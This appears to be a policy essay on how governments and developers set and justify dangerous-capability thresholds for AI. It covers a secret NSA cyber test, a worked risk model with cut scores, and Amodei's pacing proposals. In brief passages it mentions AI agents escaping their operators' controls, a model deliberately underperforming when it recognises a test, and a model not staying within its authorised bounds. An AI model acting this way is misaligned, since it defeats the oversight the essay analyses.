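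Anthropic promises to start work immediately on preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class of jailbreak. The only example it gives of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful scale would need a cut-off for action well below that, which the proposal doesn't yet contain.

### Executive Order 14409

A week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an order that was supposed to make such decisions more systematic. It gave agencies 60 days to produce a test and a framework, so neither was due until August. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had nevertheless made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

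*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

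Under a voluntary framework, developers can then ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The section on model releases does not authorise compulsory licensing, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

A developer can decline the review but not the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts more weight on false negatives, noting that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details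 about models would be a target for attackers.

On paper, a designation leads only to an invitation, so a mistaken one does little harm and a fairly rough test would be good enough. In practice, the pressure to accept may be strong. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department demanded licences from Anthropic under older powers that the order leaves intact. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". If a designation leads to such a regime, the test behind it needs much better evidence.

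### What has become public since August

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

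In the meantime, six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The US standards agency NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, the first at the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

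The accord concerns how companies monitor their own models, so a developer could comply with all of it and still not know the NSA's threshold.

### Secrecy and outside checks

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. A model can learn published questions in training, which is why OpenAI had to build a second version of ExploitBench. A government test may also use flaws that nobody has repaired, perhaps in systems the government depends on, and publishing those would show attackers what to target. A developer that knew the exact test could also train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any less dangerous.

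These reasons apply mainly to the test items. Publishers of IQ tests also keep their questions secret, but they release the reliability, the standard error and the date of the norms. Without those figures, the two sides in Joseph Smith's case could not have argued about whether a score of 72 might really mean 69 or 67. COMPAS's calculations were secret, but ProPublica could still compare its scores with arrest records. Outsiders have neither the scores from the NSA's test nor any outcomes to compare them with.

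Secrecy makes a cut-off easier to update. The NSA can move its threshold whenever models or defences change, whereas Virginia's score of 5 stayed in the statute for years after it was out of date. But auditors discovered this only because they could see both the cut-off and the research behind it. If the NSA's threshold goes out of date, only people inside the system can notice, and they may have little reason to look. An outside committee might not get the evidence even if it asked, as the National Research Council found with polygraphs.

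An outsider can't check even basic facts about a designation, such as how many runs it rests on or how the testers scored cheating. The result also depends on whether the NSA tests models with their safeguards on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test without safeguards would put them in the same category, although Fable 5 is much harder to misuse. A test with safeguards might clear Fable 5 but not show what happens after a jailbreak. Either choice is defensible, but a developer has to know which one the NSA made to contest the result or prepare for it.

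Cleared experts inside government can check the evidence and find some errors, and they probably know more about real attacks than most outsiders. But they work for the institution that a mistake would embarrass, and the people who chose the test may also be the ones who defend it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

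The case for hiding the threshold is much weaker than the case for hiding the test items. OpenAI publishes what Critical means and how it tested Astra, while restricting access to the most dangerous abilities. The NSA could likewise publish what ability it is looking for, how many runs a designation is based on, and how often a repeat test gives the same result. It could let outside reviewers with security clearances examine the rest. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from such a summary that it couldn't already learn from OpenAI's.

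## How a dangerous-capability threshold for AI can be justified

If the NSA published its cyber threshold, outsiders could check how officials had applied it, but not whether it was set at the right level. To justify the level, the NSA would need an argument that starts with how much harm people will accept and ends with a restriction. Most published thresholds start instead with an ability that sounds dangerous, without establishing how much harm is acceptable.

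In an invented case, a health ministry fears that criminals will use an AI model to shut down most of the country's hospital computers for a week. The criminals would have to break into a company that supplies many hospitals, move unnoticed from its network into the hospitals' networks, and destroy the backups. Hardly any criminal group can manage the second step, but a capable model might do it for them. The ministry's argument for restricting such models has seven premises.

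| Premise | In the example | Evidence it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | A model may add at most 1% a year to the chance of a shutdown | None can settle it, but other industries' limits help |
| Model of harm | Ten groups try each year, with a 10% chance at the first step and 10% at the last | Police and incident records, expert estimates |
| Dangerous ability | Succeeding at the middle step 10% of the time | Proof that this step is what stops attackers |
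| Test | 100 attempts on a simulated hospital network | Comparison with break-ins on real networks |
| Cut score | Four successes | Error rates, and the cost of each error |
| Action | Safeguards that keep most groups from using the model | Tests of the safeguards, and their cost to other users |
| Review | Every six months, and after any serious incident | Records of errors, new attacks and new defences |

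### From a tolerable risk to a dangerous ability

*Risk tolerance* is the amount of expected harm a decision-maker says it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from industries that already state theirs. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For each plant, the British nuclear regulator calls a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The ministry's 1% a year allows one hospital shutdown a century, which looks lax beside those figures. Whoever sets the number has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how to handle uncertainty.

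The model of harm turns this tolerance into a level of ability. Let q be the chance that the AI model gets a group through the middle step, and assume that no group could do it unaided. Then, approximately:

Yearly chance of a shutdown = 10 groups × 0.10 × q × 0.10 = 0.1 × q

To keep the yearly chance at 1% or less, q can't exceed 10%.

Nobody would know these inputs well. If police expected 30 groups instead of ten, the dangerous ability would start at 3.3%. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the threshold could belong anywhere between about 1.5% and 67%. That range is uncomfortably wide, but the ministry can at least see which estimates to improve, and a critic can argue about whether there are ten groups, which would be impossible if the threshold were defined by "significant" help.

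### Where the cut score comes from

The ministry's testers let the model attempt the middle step 100 times on the simulated network. Suppose for simplicity that the model's true success rate is either 10%, which is dangerous, or 2%, which is within the tolerance. Before testing, officials think there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Each possible number of successes then gives a different probability that it is dangerous.

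| Successes in 100 runs | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 6 | 57% |

The risk tolerance determined where the dangerous ability starts. How sure the ministry has to be that a model falls short of it depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a needless restriction. Suppose a missed danger is 99 times as harmful. By the rule for weighing errors, the ministry should restrict the model when the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. With three successes the probability is just within that limit, and with four it is above it, so the cut score is four.

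With that cut-off, the ministry would miss a dangerous model less than 1% of the time and restrict a harmless one 14% of the time. A test of only 30 attempts would be useless, given how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. Even if the model failed all 30, there would still be a 1.9% chance that it was dangerous, so the ministry would have to restrict it whatever the result.

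These figures hold only if attackers do no better than the testers. If better tools could double the model's success rate, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time in testing is already dangerous, and the test would miss it 26% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to two successes would reduce that to 4%, but the test would then restrict 60% of the harmless models. A margin for error is worth having, but it means restricting more harmless models unless the ministry also tests more. About 300 runs, with a cut-off of ten, would keep both error rates below 10%. More runs wouldn't help if the simulated network were unrealistic, or if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

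### Which restriction, and for how long

The 1% figure depends on how burdensome the restriction is. If the 99-to-1 ratio was for classifiers that block dangerous requests, the figure would be different for less or more burdensome measures.

| Restriction | Cost if needless | Act above | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of suspicious accounts | 0.1 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Blocking classifiers | 1 | 1% | 4 |
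| Access for verified users only | 10 | 9% | 5 |
| Withdrawing the model | 100 | 50% | 6 |

So one test can have several cut-offs, and a weak result can justify a mild restriction. Each row compares a restriction with doing nothing and assumes that the restriction stops all the danger. If the classifiers stopped only half of it, the ministry should use them above 2% instead of 1%. Once the cheaper measures are in place, an expensive one is justified only if reducing the remaining danger is worth the cost.

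People disagree by orders of magnitude about the ratio. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. At a ratio of 999 to 1, the ministry should restrict a model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. At 9,999 to 1 the threshold falls to 0.01%, so the ministry could clear only a model that failed all 100 attempts, and it would restrict 87% of the harmless ones. Someone who accepts such a ratio should demand a much larger test or, where none is possible, restrict every model of that kind. Others think delay would do serious harm because China might catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American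 models and methods. It concludes that if American companies held models back longer before release, the gap would probably stay about the same or even widen, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. If so, delaying a release harms national security less than opponents of delay assume, although patients and businesses would still have to wait for the model.

The model of harm can also be used to work out how strong the safeguards must be. If an AI model succeeds at the middle step 60% of the time, the yearly chance of a shutdown is 6%, and safeguards have to stop five in six groups to bring it back to 1%. A developer can test whether safeguards meet that target, which isn't possible if the commitment is only to "apply appropriate safeguards".

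The last premise is that somebody will notice when the other premises stop being true. If hospitals moved their backups offline and the attackers' chance of destroying them fell from 10% to 1%, the yearly risk would stay within the tolerance even with a model that never failed, and the ministry should lift the restriction. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends making a named body with the right information and expertise responsible for updating a rule, and scheduling periodic reviews, neither of which was in place for Virginia's score of 5.

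### Should a risk estimate decide?

The ministry's method is close to what Koessler and her co-authors recommend. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds. They suggest that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can evaluate an ability more reliably than a risk. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

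One advantage they list is that a stated risk threshold prevents motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, since a company can't quietly decide after a test that the risk it found is fine. They concede that a threshold also creates an incentive to produce low risk estimates. In the example, a developer that persuaded the ministry to expect five criminal groups instead of ten would double the permitted success rate to 20%. They want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, partly because of this incentive but mainly because risks from AI are so hard to estimate reliably. That leaves a good deal of discretion, but the developer would have to defend its estimate of five groups in public, ideally before it had a model ready to sell.

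Developers have mostly not stated a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, usually because its thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

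The audit scores what a policy contains, not how good the commitments are or whether the company keeps them. The criteria come from a framework whose lead author is one of the auditors. A company that rejects the comparison with nuclear power will also reject much of the score. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since the audit. But anyone can check the finding on risk tolerance by looking in the policies for a number, or even a testable description.

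Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague early policies as a first product release, which companies should try out and improve. He thinks critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them, than to complain about a lack of rigour. This is a good defence of rough tests and provisional cut scores, which do improve with use, but a weaker defence of leaving out the risk tolerance, because a company doesn't need years of research to say how much risk it is willing to impose. Revision can also weaken a policy. Stelling and colleagues found that this had happened to some commitments without clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company explains each change.

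*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's problems into those caused by a lack of scientific consensus, by a conflict with established risk management, or by a failure to do what people already agree on. These causes have different remedies. Better research could improve an estimate of how many groups would attack hospitals, but the missing tolerances look more like a failure to do what was agreed, because 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable".

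Some critics think the probabilities are too uncertain to justify a threshold this way. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, criticises a related scheme in which a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, using an argument called a *safety case*. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover therefore expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements, under strong pressure to let development continue, and says companies would probably carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

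Westover would prefer restrictions that don't depend on judging each model, such as barring companies from using any AI model less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they spend on that research. Such blanket restrictions still depend on a probability, because they are worthwhile only if the danger is likely enough to outweigh the loss from restricting harmless models. Westover thinks recent incidents already show that it is. The disagreement is over whether testing each model adds anything. In the ministry's 30-run test it didn't, because even a perfect result left the probability above 1%. If every available test of a dangerous ability is like that, Westover is right, and adopting a blanket rule is more honest. I don't think this is obviously true of tests for cyber abilities, where testers can run hundreds of attempts. It is much more plausible for abilities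 that nobody can test directly.

### Training compute as a first filter

A regulator can't run hundreds of attempts on every AI model in the world, so many proposals have two stages. Regulators first use a measure that is easy to obtain to pick out the models that might be dangerous, and testers then examine only those. The usual measure is *training compute*, the number of operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and puts stricter duties on its developer.

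Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but a practical filter, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training. Filtering first can raise the share of dangerous models among those tested, so that more of the models a test flags are in fact dangerous. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Testing every model would catch nine dangerous ones and flag 99 harmless ones. If a compute filter first selected 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, the same test would catch about eight dangerous models and flag about three harmless ones.

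A dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold is never tested, so improving the test won't help. Such models will probably become more common if the threshold stays where it is. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations to produce would take about an eighth as many after three years. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the large model's ability without most of the compute. Training compute also doesn't account for gains after training, when users give the model better tools or let it reason for longer. Nor does it reflect subject matter, so a small model trained on genetic data could be more worrying than a huge one trained on novels. LawAI thinks compute thresholds are effective for limiting a policy to the right models but should be combined with other tools.

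One alternative is to filter companies instead of models. The proposed FRONTIER Act, as Policy Gradients describes it, would require a licensed outside body to assess any developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. This would cover all of such a company's models, however efficiently it trains them. But a company that had spent $20 billion and earned almost nothing would not need this assessment, because a developer has to meet both conditions.

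OpenAI has suggested a measure that falls between compute and a test of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes basing shared capability thresholds on *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

Perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

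OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and it has a similar weakness to an IQ score used to justify surgery. It may track general ability well without showing whether a model can attack a hospital. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity might still be a better first filter than compute, since it would reflect gains in training efficiency that compute misses. OpenAI also wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is more directly related to the danger than perplexity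 is.

### Checking a threshold before a disaster

The ministry can't wait for hospitals to shut down to find out whether its threshold was right, and it would learn very slowly if it did. If the true risk were 5% a year, five times the tolerance, the chance of ten years without a shutdown would still be 60%, compared with 90% at the tolerated 1%. Ten such years would therefore favour the ministry's estimate by only three to two, and by then several generations of models would have been replaced. The restrictions also make it impossible to see what would have happened without them, just as detention makes it impossible to see what a prisoner would have done if released. Stelling and colleagues add that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

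Aviation engineers face part of this problem too, because they can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by waiting. One aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the rate for the whole aircraft. A ministry can do something similar by checking each step in its model of harm, although attackers, unlike aircraft parts, adapt.

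Trials can check whether the middle step is the obstacle. The ministry could hire security testers of ordinary skill, give half of them the AI model, and compare how many in each group get through the simulated network. If the group without the model did as well, the threshold would be based on the wrong ability. Such a trial measures uplift on only one step, and, as with the biology trials, it is hard to design one that represents an attacker who has months to work.

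The ministry has to ask experts how many groups will try, or what they will try next. It should at least choose experts whose past forecasts have been scored. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. If events of some kind happen 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% will average 0.090, and an overconfident one who always says 1% will average 0.098. That gap is so small that it would take about 180 questions for it to reach twice its standard error. Scored records can therefore help identify people who are badly wrong about fairly common events, such as whether criminals will use a new technique within a year, but they are much less useful for deciding whom to trust about a catastrophe.

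*Near misses* are useful evidence because they happen more often than disasters. In the ministry's model, nine of every ten groups that reach the hospitals fail to destroy the backups. A yearly risk of 1% therefore implies that a group will reach the hospitals about once in ten years. If two did so in a single year, the ministry should suspect its model, because that would happen by chance only about once in 200 years if the model were right. It could then tighten the threshold without waiting for a disaster. This works only if hospitals and developers report near misses, and they have obvious reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a similar near miss for any safety argument that assumed agents stay inside a test.

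The ministry also needs a second team to repeat the tests, preferably one that the developer doesn't choose or pay. If each team would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. If the second team reused the first one's simulated network, it would repeat most of the same mistakes, and both might still miss a dangerous model nearly 10% of the time. Replication is more useful when the second team builds its own test from the written definition of the ability, which also shows whether the definition is clear enough for two teams to understand it the same way.

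### A bar that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows the problem with restricting a model without a published threshold. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, and it reportedly "didn't quite meet the bar".

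The decision may well have been right, and much of the burden fell on OpenAI itself. But an outsider can't say what the standard for release was, how many tests GPT-6.1 failed, how close it came to passing, or what would have to change before OpenAI released it. Anyone could compare the published definition of Critical with the exploits that OpenAI described for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but no such comparison is possible for GPT-6.1. Nor could anyone tell if OpenAI relaxed the standard for its next model because a competitor was about to release one.

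There is a case for giving developers some discretion. GPT-6.1's problem was its behaviour, and a company that acted only on its published capability thresholds might have released the model. It therefore makes sense to treat a published threshold as a minimum, so that a developer must restrict any model that crosses it and may restrict others too. A developer that wants to release a model that has crossed the threshold should have to explain why.

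Governments are in a different position because developers can't decline their restrictions. ARI (2026), an American policy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". The federal threshold for cyber abilities is secret, so it has done little to resolve that complaint.

Anthropic's latest voluntary delay is also hard to check. In November the company said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because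 it disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its filing for the stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk provides a modest outside check on whether the delay happened, but not on whether six weeks was enough.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Anthropic's chief executive announced that delay in an essay asking Congress to make this kind of restraint compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, outlines a law with five elements:

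- Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
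- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- A model that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which exempts safety research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports this position but criticises much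 else in Amodei's essay.

The proposals cover the later premises of the argument better than the early ones. Incident reports would supply information about near misses, embedded evaluators would make replication easier, and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But "unacceptable risk" doesn't set a risk tolerance until someone says what is acceptable, and phrases like "significantly greater capabilities" have caused trouble in the biology thresholds. This vagueness matters a great deal for the power to stop a model altogether, but less for the waiting period, because an unnecessary two-month wait does far less harm than an unnecessary ban.

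The testers' capacity also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which the federal testing centre, CAISI, had to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a rule would be weak if CAISI lacked the staff to test models on time. Amodei would give the government the power to block models. But an agency that has this power and can't test a model in time must either allow its release or delay it while knowing little about it.

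Most of Amodei's colleagues in AI safety think he hasn't gone far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, fully supports the first three elements and accepts the blocking power, though he expects contested judgement calls. He disputes Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", because he thinks this would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project, where he works, has modelled how much each measure would delay two milestones.

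| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the one for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Still, they are a reason not to judge a restriction by its length. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a delay can set Anthropic back substantially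 against its competitors and still give the public only a few more days before dangerous capabilities arrive.

Westover's other objection, which applies to the fifth element, is that waiting for a dangerous capability before stopping is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than you thought. A threshold can allow for this if the people who set it know how fast the capability is growing and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose the success rate on the ministry's middle step doubles every four months, and safeguards take eight months to build. The ministry should then trigger work on the safeguards at a success rate of 2.5%, two doublings below the dangerous 10%. But this depends on steady growth. If the success rate jumped from 2% to 20% in one model generation, the safeguards would not be ready in time. Westover also worries that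 blocking models on the evidence of risky behaviour will discourage companies from running the tests that might reveal it. Compulsory tests by outsiders would reduce that problem, if the law specified them well enough.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his charge that when rules are made for companies with "armies of lawyers", the incumbents write them and shut others out. Anthropic would certainly benefit if its rivals had to match precautions it already takes. The charge is weaker against a threshold that exempts small developers, because it would burden the incumbents first. But compliance has fixed costs, which are the greatest burden for a company that has just grown past the threshold.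 Publishing the risk tolerance and the model of harm would help, because a newcomer could then show that a requirement did not reduce the risk.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) includes several other criticisms. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, says nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Anthropic's lobbying record doesn't count against the proposals themselves. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

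A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The pause would require little measurement beyond deciding what counts as advanced, but the ban would need a capability threshold. Officials would have to decide which abilities count, how to test them against people's, and how to treat a system that is far better than any human at mathematics but worse than most at running a shop.
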